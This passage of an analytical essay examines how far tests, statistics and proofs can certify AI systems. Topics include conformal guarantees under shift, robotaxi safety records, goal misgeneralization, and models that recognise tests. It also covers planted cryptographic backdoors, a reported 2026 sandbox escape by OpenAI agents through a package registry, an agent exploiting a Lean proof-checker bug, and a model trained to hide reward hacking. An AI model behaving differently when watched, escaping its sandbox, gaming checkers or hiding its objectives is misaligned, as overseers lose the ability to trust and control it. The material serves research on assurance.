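The method assumes that the right answer for any input has not changed. It also requires old data for every kind of input now in use, and accurate weights. Large weights make the sample less informative. If Spanish requests rose from 1% to 50%, about 30 of the 3,000 old requests would have to represent half of the new ones. By a standard approximation, the weighted sample would be about as informative as 119 unweighted requests.

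An experiment on handwritten digits shows how the central assumption can fail. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) altered the appearance of the images and added noise, while keeping the mix of digits the same. Noise can make an image ambiguous between two digits that were easy to tell apart before, so the relation between images and answers may change, and reweighting is generally not enough. The thresholds were set on clean images with a target of 80% coverage, but coverage fell to 72% with mild noise, 37% with more and 24% with the most. At the highest noise level the average set contained only 0.41 answers, so more than half of the sets were empty, and a user would at least have noticed that something was wrong.

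When the mix of correct answers has changed, the weights depend on the answer instead of the input. Priye and colleagues tested this on CLINC, a set of requests to a conversational assistant, some of them outside its scope. They used selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its answer appears reliable enough, and aimed for 90% accuracy. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, accuracy with the old thresholds was only 75%.

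| Method | Right answers, among those given | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Using exact weights restored the guarantee, but the system then declined more than half of the requests. A company would normally have to estimate the weights, and in this experiment the system did not meet the target with estimated weights.

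### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Companies have many new requests but few labels for them. Monitoring the requests alone cannot detect a change in the relation between requests and correct answers if the requests have not changed.

Suppose that in March, before anyone knew that the cleaning product could be made into a poison, the company received a million requests. Of these, 1,000 were dangerous, and the filter missed one. Another 200 were requests to buy the product in bulk, which the filter correctly let through. In April, after the discovery, people sent exactly the same requests. The 200 bulk orders were now dangerous too, so the filter missed 201 of 1,200 dangerous requests, or about 17%. The inputs, scores and decisions were identical to those in March, so any monitor that examines only these would give the same reading in both months. Reweighting wouldn't help, because every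 weight would be 1.

In practice, when the relation changes, something visible often changes too. After such a discovery, more people would probably ask about the product, and an alert company might notice. But it would need the correct labels to work out how many requests the filter was missing.

A guarantee from unlabelled data therefore has to come from assumptions about how the world can change. Siahkali and colleagues assume that the mix of right answers stays the same, that the images of each digit move by no more than a fixed distance, and that the classifier's scores change at a limited rate as an image moves. They then calibrate on new images, using the classifier's own predictions as labels. Average coverage is at least

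1 − α − L − kρ,

where α is the permitted error rate, L is the classifier's loss on the old data (a penalty for wrong and narrowly right answers), k is the limit on how fast scores change and ρ is the average distance that images move. With α = 0.2, L = 0.1 and kρ = 0.15, for example, coverage is at least 55%.

The simple version of this method raised coverage at the highest noise level from 24% to 33%. A refined version, which replaces uncertain predictions with random labels to make the sets larger, reached 53%. Using real labels for the noisy images gave the intended 80%, but the sets then contained an average of 5.5 of the ten digits.

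Alarms based on unlabelled data can also fail to help anyone decide what to do. Lee examined eight prediction tasks in a company's supply-chain records, such as predicting the payment terms for an order. The models were trained on data from before February 2020. Lee calibrated the models' prediction sets for 90% coverage on data from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, then tested the sets on data from after July 2020.

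| Task | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms for an order | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% |

Standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight tasks, but the strength of the alarm had almost no relation to the loss of coverage. The detectors correctly detected that the data were different but could not detect whether the difference affected a particular model.

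A model's reliance on its most important input was a better clue to how much coverage it would lose. The models for shipping conditions and sales group both relied mainly on the sales document number, and the training and test data had only about 2% of these numbers in common. Across the eight tasks, the share of a model's total reliance that fell on its most important input had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. Lee suggests treating a share above 40% as a warning, but calls this cut-off exploratory. The model for sales offices was above it and lost almost no coverage. The measure also worked much less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree models in the main study.

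### Using fresh labels to adapt or to refuse

If the right answer becomes known soon after each prediction, a system can adjust as it goes. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed error level α with a working level αₜ and updates it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1, a miss lowers the working level by 0.9γ, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.1γ, which makes the next set smaller. Nine hits cancel one miss.

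The method needs no assumption about how the data change, and its long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if an opponent chooses every case. The method returns every possible answer when the working level falls below 0, so it cannot miss, and an empty set when the level rises above 1, so it is sure to miss. The level therefore can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Adding up all the steps shows that, after T predictions starting from α = 0.1, the miss rate differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). For γ = 0.01, this bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 0.9 points after 10,000.

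However, the guarantee covers only the average over time, so a system could meet it by producing nine useless sets that contain every possible answer and then one empty set. In Lee's study, the method restored 72 percentage points of coverage for sales groups, but the sets included 74–89% of the 459 possible groups. It did better for shipping conditions, where a set included about 30% of the 45 possibilities. The company's filter couldn't use the method because nobody labels most of the requests.

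The alternative is to draw a fresh labelled sample from the new conditions and repeat the certification, which may not produce a certificate. This works for any kind of change, but it assumes that the sample is random and that conditions stay the same until the next sample is drawn.

Priye and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and answers in CLINC by turning some of the system's confident right answers into errors while leaving the requests as they were. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought the share of right answers back to 91%, but the system could answer only about half of the requests. At 10%, it failed to obtain a certificate in any of the repetitions and answered nothing. This was correct, because if a tenth of the most trusted answers are wrong, no threshold can keep the error rate safely below 10%.

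Users keep receiving answers under the old certificate, which no longer holds, until someone discovers the change, and that can take a long time. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. It detected a change of 2.5% severity within 2,000 probes only 11% of the time.

### The same questions with a different system

A company can break its own guarantee by changing how it runs a model, even if its users stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studies two settings that operators often change after calibration. One is the number format, since storing a model's weights with fewer bits saves memory. The other is temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely answers.

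Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives a wrong answer 60%, the right answer 30% and a third answer 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. A prediction set that includes every answer above 25% contains the right answer at temperature 1 but not at 0.5, even though the model ranks the answers in the same order.

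The researchers tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of format and temperature. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they ran the models in a four-bit format at temperature 0.5, with a target of 90%.

| Settings used for calibration | Average coverage on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| The same as in use | 90.2% |
| Different (average of the other 11) | 63.9% |
| Different (the worst for each model) | 50.8% |

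The losses were smaller on three other datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting which changes would do harm. Mixing calibration data from all 12 settings gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating separately for each setting and then using the loosest threshold restored the target coverage in nearly all cases, but it produced larger sets. It also protects only against the settings included in the calibration. The danger is greater for a customer whose supplier changes settings without notice than for a company that controls its own settings and can recalibrate when it changes them.

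The surrounding conversation can have a similar effect, and an attacker may control it. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They showed the models the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other models all gave the right answer, or disagreed, coverage rose to about 94%.

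Coverage depends only on which scores cross the threshold, so Hu and Su could account for the loss exactly. In one run, the pressure moved the right answer out of the prediction set in 19.8% of cases and into it in 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points.

Coverage fell much further on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at the tenth of questions whose right answers had scored just well enough to be included. Coverage on these fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An attacker can find vulnerable questions without knowing the right answers. In another experiment, the attacker targeted only the 10% of questions on which the system's reported confidence was lowest. Coverage on those fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that a company watching the average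 might easily ignore.

Reweighting can't fix this because the questions are the same, so every weight is 1. Treating the conversation as part of the input would make this an ordinary change in the mix of inputs. But Hu and Su argue that the weights would then depend on how often each conversation occurs, and the attacker can change that after seeing the company's estimate.

Calibrating under the same pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts alone only when the set has a single answer would have acted on 3.6% of questions and sent nearly all the others to a person. Without the pressure or the new calibration, it would have acted on 44.6%.

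With a separate threshold for each model, coverage under pressure was 61% for Qwen2.5-7B but 90% for Gemma-2-9B. The larger Qwen2.5-32B did little better than the 7B model, falling to 63%. All of these models are fairly small by current standards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in leading systems. The logical point applies to any model whose answers depend on context, including one that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

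### Testing under the new conditions

A red team can create new conditions before users meet them. Testers can write requests in Spanish, compress the filter or invent a conversation full of wrong answers, without knowing how common any of these will be. Hu and Su recommend choosing between models with a test of this kind, which measures how often a model abandons its right answer when its peers disagree. In two groups of six models, this rate had rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 with coverage under pressure, while the models' ordinary accuracy and confidence predicted that coverage poorly.

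A test result may also stop holding when the system changes. The three misses in the company's search report show a weakness in the version that the testers attacked, but someone has to replay them to find out whether the next version has it too. A clean result is harder to transfer, since a new version may have weaknesses that the old one lacked. Even a very long test may not have included the conditions that matter, as the record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows.

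In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's rate was no higher, the fleet would have to drive

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

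Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached that distance by carrying passengers. In September 2026, it reported on more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to the end of June. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the report, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Even with no deaths, 270 million miles would be slightly too few to show that the death rate was no worse than the human rate Kalra and Paddock used. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is far stronger. Up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers.

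Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that every mile has the same chance of a failure. Real miles differ by place, time of day, type of road and software version. Waymo adjusts for place by reweighting the human crash rate to match where its cars drive within each city. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are yearly averages.

A safety result can depend heavily on where the system operates. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 62% fewer in Los Angeles. If Waymo had driven only in Los Angeles, its headline figure would have been 62% with the same cars.

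The choice of comparison also matters. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. But ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 71% in Los Angeles and 76% in Phoenix. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The institute counted crashes from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo's own figures count injuries and include later years. Both studies favour Waymo overall, but their results differ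 on where its advantage is greatest, so neither can safely be used to predict the figure in a new city.

Driving on freeways was a bigger change for Waymo than driving in a new city. It began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. In May 2026, it suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami because its software needed to handle construction zones better (SFist, 2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes a recall of 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which they drove past ramp closure signs or entered closed work zones.

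Waymo changed its software and gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets.

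The crash record and the regulator's decision are compatible. The human crash rates in Waymo's comparison cover surface streets but not freeways. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have appeared in its crash figures even if the comparison had included freeways. Closures are also rare, so 270 million miles of mostly ordinary driving may include few useful tests of how the cars handle them, yet one mistake at a closure could kill a road worker. The 13 earlier incidents were more informative about this danger than all the miles without a crash.

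The November incidents also show that the repair after May was not sufficient. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes so constantly that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past. The same caution applies to past failures, but this one happened again after the company tried to fix it.

California will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. More miles on city streets would do little to show this. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter at most one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to drive them past about 3,000 independent closures, typical of those they will meet, without a wrong entry. If it found a failure and changed the software, it would have to start counting again.

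## Stating a claim about goals so that evidence can bear on it

A regulator can specify the behaviour it wants from a robotaxi, such as staying out of closed lanes. Suppliers of general-purpose AI agents often claim more broadly that the system is aligned or wants what its users want. Such a claim can mean several things, each requiring different evidence.

Suppose the company buys an AI agent that reads incoming invoices and pays them. The company intends it to pay what the company owes and nothing else. Testers draw 1,000 of last month's invoices at random, and the agent handles them all correctly. The supplier could then make any of these claims.

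| Claim | Example | Logical form | Evidence that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test record | It handled all 1,000 test invoices correctly. | A finite list of facts | A complete log and correct scoring |
| Behaviour claim | It mishandles at most 0.3% of invoices like last month's. | For all x in S, the property holds; or the failure rate under D is at most ε | A proof, or a random sample |
| Unwatched claim | It does equally well when it can tell that nobody is testing it. | The same, for every combination of an input and a sign of being tested or not | A proof that covers both cases, or a sample from situations that the agent takes for real use |
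| Goal claim | It is trying to pay what the company owes and nothing else. | A particular objective causes the behaviour | Facts about the agent's internals or training, and an agreed definition of "objective" |

Each claim goes further beyond the test results than the one above it. The 0.3% figure comes from the rule of three and assumes only that the invoices were drawn at random. But every invoice in the sample was part of a test, so the sample alone can't support the claim about unwatched behavior. The goal claim goes beyond what the agent does to why it does it.

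The goal claim doesn't imply the others, because an agent trying to pay the right amount can still misread a number. A buyer who cares mainly about correct payments should therefore ask for evidence about payments.

The company also has to write down what it intends before it sees the results. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) points out that people can call almost any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards. If an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000, its makers would probably have been delighted. But a definition of alignment based on outcomes would make that system misaligned in retrospect if transformers later did serious harm. Großmann recommends judging a system against a target fixed in advance, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time.

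### Why good behaviour fits more than one goal

Suppose every valid invoice last month had a purchase order number and no fraudulent one did. An agent that had learned to pay any invoice with an order number would have the same perfect record as one that paid only valid invoices. The two would behave differently only when a fraudulent invoice had an order number, so testing on last month's invoices, however many there were, could not reveal which agent the company had bought.

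Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced this problem in the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

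The researchers call reaching the coin the intended objective and moving right the behavioural objective. A test on new levels from the training source would have given a high score. A statistical bound calculated from that score would have been correct, but nobody could have used it to tell the two objectives apart.

Including training levels where the two objectives lead to different places helped. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on the changed levels without receiving any reward there.

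Langosco and colleagues also give a way to test the claim that an agent pursues the wrong goal. One lists candidate goals, calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and updates the odds. To use invented figures, suppose a coin-seeking agent would reach a moved coin on 90% of levels, and a right-moving agent would hit it by accident on 30%. Missing the coin on five levels out of five would then be (0.7/0.1)⁵, or about 17,000, times as likely for the right-moving agent as for the coin-seeking one. A thousand levels with the coin at the end would leave the odds unchanged if both agents do equally well there.

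This method compares only goals that somebody has listed. An agent that heads for tall, left-facing walls would also run to the end of a CoinRun level, so the researchers needed further experiments to favour "move right" as the explanation. The intended goal can be unclear too. They trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, which the training did not settle.

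More varied tests can distinguish between goals that lead to different behaviour in at least one situation. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some ambiguity about an agent's goals would remain even if an observer knew what the agent would do in every situation. They were studying how an AI system might infer a person's preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

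They describe an agent as a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour π. So p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. There is also a less trivial alternative. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

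(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

The agent's behaviour therefore fits both "it wants R and plans well" and "it wants the opposite of R and plans so badly that it gets R".

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The reversed pair takes hardly any longer to describe than the original, and the simplest pairs include absurd ones, such as an agent that values nothing and happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description, assuming a "reasonable" programming language. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation alone cannot supply.

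The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour everywhere, so for many purposes it doesn't matter, but it does if somebody changes the planner. Suppose the supplier gives the invoice agent better planning and expects its goal to stay the same. The upgrade will improve the agent if its goal is to pay invoices correctly, but make it worse if its goal is to pay them incorrectly and it has been failing. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, the supplier can examine the network and its training, but it still has to say what would count as a goal inside the network.

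### When the model can recognise a test

The CoinRun researchers could separate two goals by moving the coin. This is harder if what changes the agent's behaviour is the test itself.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent whose actions depend on the interaction so far and on a signal correlated with being tested. If two agents act identically whenever they receive this signal, no finite set of tests that all give the signal can distinguish them, even if they act very differently without it. As an example, Santos-Grueiro trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently otherwise.

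This proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Such a model need not be deceiving anyone, because it might just have overfitted to the way tests look. Santos-Grueiro also accepts that tests can find violations and measure compliance under stated conditions.

The value of a clean result depends on how many of the tests the model recognises. Suppose a misaligned model fails on 1% of trials that it doesn't recognise as tests and never fails on those it does recognise, while an aligned model never fails at all. If the misaligned model recognises a share r of the trials, the likelihood ratio in favour of the aligned model after n clean trials is

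1 / [1 − 0.01(1 − r)]ⁿ.

| Share of tests recognised | Likelihood ratio after 1,000 clean trials | Chance that the model is misaligned, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23,000 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 150 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 99% | 1.1 | 47.5% |
| 99.9% | 1.01 | 49.8% |

The same clean record can therefore be overwhelming evidence against misalignment or almost none.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, so recognising one test makes the model no more likely to recognise the next. Under that assumption, running more trials can make up for the tests the model recognises. Even if it recognised 99.9% of them, about a million clean trials would bring the ratio back to 23,000.

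But tests in one campaign often share software, wording and subject matter, so a model that recognises one may recognise them all. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of recognising the whole campaign and otherwise recognises none of it. A misaligned model then has at least a 10% chance of a clean record, and the ratio can never exceed 10, however many trials the testers run. If the model instead had an independent 10% chance of recognising each trial, 1,000 clean trials would give a ratio of about 8,400. Kaur argues more generally that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all the evidence depends on that policy, and combining several kinds of test can't provide more information than that policy does.

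Strictly, r should count only the tests on which recognition changes what the model does. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are only weakly related. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test without saying so, which means testers cannot set r to zero just because a model never mentions being tested.

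To support the unwatched claim, the company could check a random sample of the agent's payments in ordinary use. This works less well for rare, high-stakes situations. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models could reasonably suspect a test whenever they get a task that nobody yet gives them in real use, however realistic the setting.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

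A dishonest supplier can hide failures much more thoroughly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control the classifier's answers, and keeps the secret key. Anyone with the key can change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it.

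One of their methods can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but infeasible to forge without the key. The altered classifier changes its answer when the details of an application contain a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, testers who can only submit applications will not find any on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

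The bank could therefore test a random sample and correctly conclude that the failure rate is very low, even though a small change can flip a decision. A red team would also find nothing, but this would be just as likely for a classifier without the backdoor, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1.

A buyer who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a buyer who has the complete network and its training data, but only for two simple types of model, one of which is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To detect this, the buyer would have to solve problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. No algorithm can detect the backdoors in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026),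 however long it runs.

These backdoors are also an obstacle to proof. Suppose a network looks exactly like an honestly trained, robust one, but a small change to any input can flip its answer. A sound verifier can't certify this network as robust. If the verifier is efficient, it can almost never certify the honestly trained network either, because the certificate would make it possible to tell the two apart.

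The buyer can still reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. The supplier could prove that it ran an agreed training algorithm with random numbers that the buyer provided. Adding noise to the inputs, as in randomised smoothing, can also disable a backdoor, but the buyer needs to know the most that the trigger could change an input.

All these backdoors were planted deliberately, so they don't show that ordinary training hides a wrong goal equally well. Even a saboteur may need to do more than poison the training data to hide a backdoor this well. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) also distinguishes poisoning-based backdoors from cryptographic ones.

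### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that proof can't establish alignment either, because of a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem is about properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. Given any program M and a program Q that does something harmful, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation and then runs Q if M finishes. The new program causes harm exactly when M finishes. An algorithm that could tell whether any given program ever causes harm could therefore also tell whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve.

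The theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, it doesn't rule out an answer about a particular program. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless, and the proofs about libsignal and the open-source libraries are much larger examples. Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given system of axioms, but that is no reason to think a particular program is one of them.

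Rice's theorem also doesn't directly address the goal claim. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* stresses that the theorem covers what a program accepts, not what the machine does while running. If two programs have identical outputs, any property the theorem covers must therefore hold for both or neither. If agents that behave identically can have different objectives, having the intended objective isn't such a property.

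In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and reply, as Omohundro did to Dickson, that engineers should build systems that are provable from the start. An ordinary neural network always finishes its calculation, so one could in principle check every input, but there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible messages of just 100 eight-bit characters, far too many to check in practice. They therefore propose filtering each output through a judge function. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then provably never returns an output that the judge rejects, whatever the network does.

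The proof is correct, but the difficulty now lies in building a reliable judge. If the judge is a learned filter with a 0.1% miss rate, the system can still output whatever the filter misses. A judge that checks outputs one at a time can also miss a harmful plan whose steps all look innocent. In their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues note that running a model in a loop, as agents do, can remove the guarantee that it finishes, and they suggest forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also admit that a system that always stops is not necessarily aligned, so the word "resolve" in the published paper's title is an overstatement.

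*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that the problem remains for finite machines. Checking one fixed finite system is possible in principle, though it may take far too long. But no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds across all possible finite systems, or decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Having a second AI system supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would raise the same questions.

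A buyer needs a guarantee only for the system on offer, not for all possible finite systems. The point about self-modification is more useful, because a certificate for today's version doesn't cover versions the system later turns itself into. But here too the theorem rules out only a general method. Engineers could build a system that installs a change only if a checker accepts a proof that the change preserves safety. Gumbau Mezquita would say that such a system is no longer fully general, but that loss of generality may be acceptable.

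Engineers can limit a system's behavior without predicting it, as they did with the water-tank controller. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems on undecidability that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably, but that alone would not prevent engineers from limiting it.

Großmann collects results on how hard verification can be even when it is possible. For one idealised type of transformer, checking even simple properties is EXPSPACE-complete, which is provably harder than verifying ReLU networks, an NP-complete problem. These results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to check.

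### Safety, provability and the July breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many with computer-checkable proofs. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) argues that the two events involved the same process, in which a statistical model proposes attacks or proofs and a program checks whether each one works.

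The difference is whether people wanted an example to exist. "This theorem has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, meaning that one example can establish it. "This sandbox has no escape" is a Π₁ statement. It covers every possible attempt, so one escape refutes it, but no list of failed attempts proves it. In July the agents found an escape, which the defenders had hoped did not exist.

Kang and Kim also prove that a better AI model doesn't change this. Any search that eventually gives up will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however cleverly it chooses what to try. They are careful to add that a proof about one particular program remains possible, and they identify four places where risk remains after someone has found one:

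- The program that checks proofs may have a bug. Lean's developers fixed one such bug in the kernel in version 4.32.1 and three more problems in version 4.34.0. An OpenAI agent had turned one of the three into two ways of proving a false statement.
- The axioms may be inconsistent, in which case they can prove anything.
- The definitions may not express what people mean by "escape" or "harm".
- The mathematical model may not match the deployed system. The July agents got out through a package registry. The tests had treated it as a channel for downloading software, but it could also send requests to other servers. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

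This list is the most useful part of the paper for a buyer. The undecidability theorem adds less, because a company usually wants to know about one sandbox, not all programs, and Kang and Kim concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real machine, which has finite memory. The remaining argument rests on Dijkstra's observation about testing and the fact that a real machine has far too many states to check one by one.

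Kang and Kim's definition of assurance is also too strict for many purposes. They call a statement assured only if someone has derived it, and they allow no degrees of assurance. Under this definition, a claim about how a system will handle its next input is equally unassured whether the system has passed 3,000 random tests or one. But 3,000 passed tests support a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, while one supports a limit of only 95%. Kang and Kim reject reasoning that simply assumes independent draws from one source, because nobody can derive that assumption. Yet by their own account, nobody can derive the match between a proof's model and the deployed system either. Both the proof and the sample depend on facts about the world that someone has to check.

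Their argument also doesn't apply to the goal claim. A program can check whether a given run escaped from the sandbox, which is why "no run escapes" is Π₁. We have no comparable check for whether the agent was pursuing the intended objective during a run. Until someone defines one, the goal claim is neither Π₁ nor Σ₁.

### Whether a limit on harm makes the goal claim unnecessary

Suppose the company's bank pays only accounts on an approved list and caps total payments at €20,000 a day. If the bank's software works as specified, the invoice agent can't cost the company more than €20,000 a day through these payments, whatever it is trying to do. The company can decide whether that risk is acceptable without knowing the agent's goals.

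Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests struggle to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system detects features unique to the test and behaves well only there. Part of the appeal of guaranteed safe AI is that a proved limit on harm avoids this problem, since it doesn't depend on how the system behaved in a test.

The case for answering no starts with η, the probability that the real world is not among those in the world model. In the earlier example, η was 0.05 but added only 0.0005 to the risk, assuming that one omitted possibility in a hundred led to harm. That assumption is reasonable for a water tank, because storms arrive by chance. But an agent with the wrong goal might search for possibilities the engineers overlooked, such as emailing the bookkeeper to ask for a new account to go on the approved list. The added risk could then be close to 0.05, so anyone who relies on the lower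 figure is also relying on a claim about what the agent will try to do.

The company also can't write a rule like the payment cap to prevent subtly bad advice about which suppliers to trust. To use an agent for this advice, it needs evidence about how the agent behaves across a wide range of situations. Evidence about the agent's goals would help with the situations nobody thought to test.

Even a true claim about an AI system's goals would not rule out every harm. Großmann argues that systems can each be aligned with their owners and still do damage together. If every company's agent delayed payments for as long as the law allowed, as its owner wished, small suppliers could run out of cash even though no agent had the wrong goal.

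## Gathering evidence about goals from audits and from a model's internals

Nobody can look up a trained model's goals, so there is normally no way to check an auditor's answer. Researchers get around this by deliberately giving a model an objective and asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, then on examples of exploiting some of them. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also began to exploit errors that only the documents had mentioned. This is fairly good evidence that the model had the goal of doing whatever the scoring program rewards, because a model that had only copied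 habits from the examples would not be expected to exploit those other errors.

Four teams then audited the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

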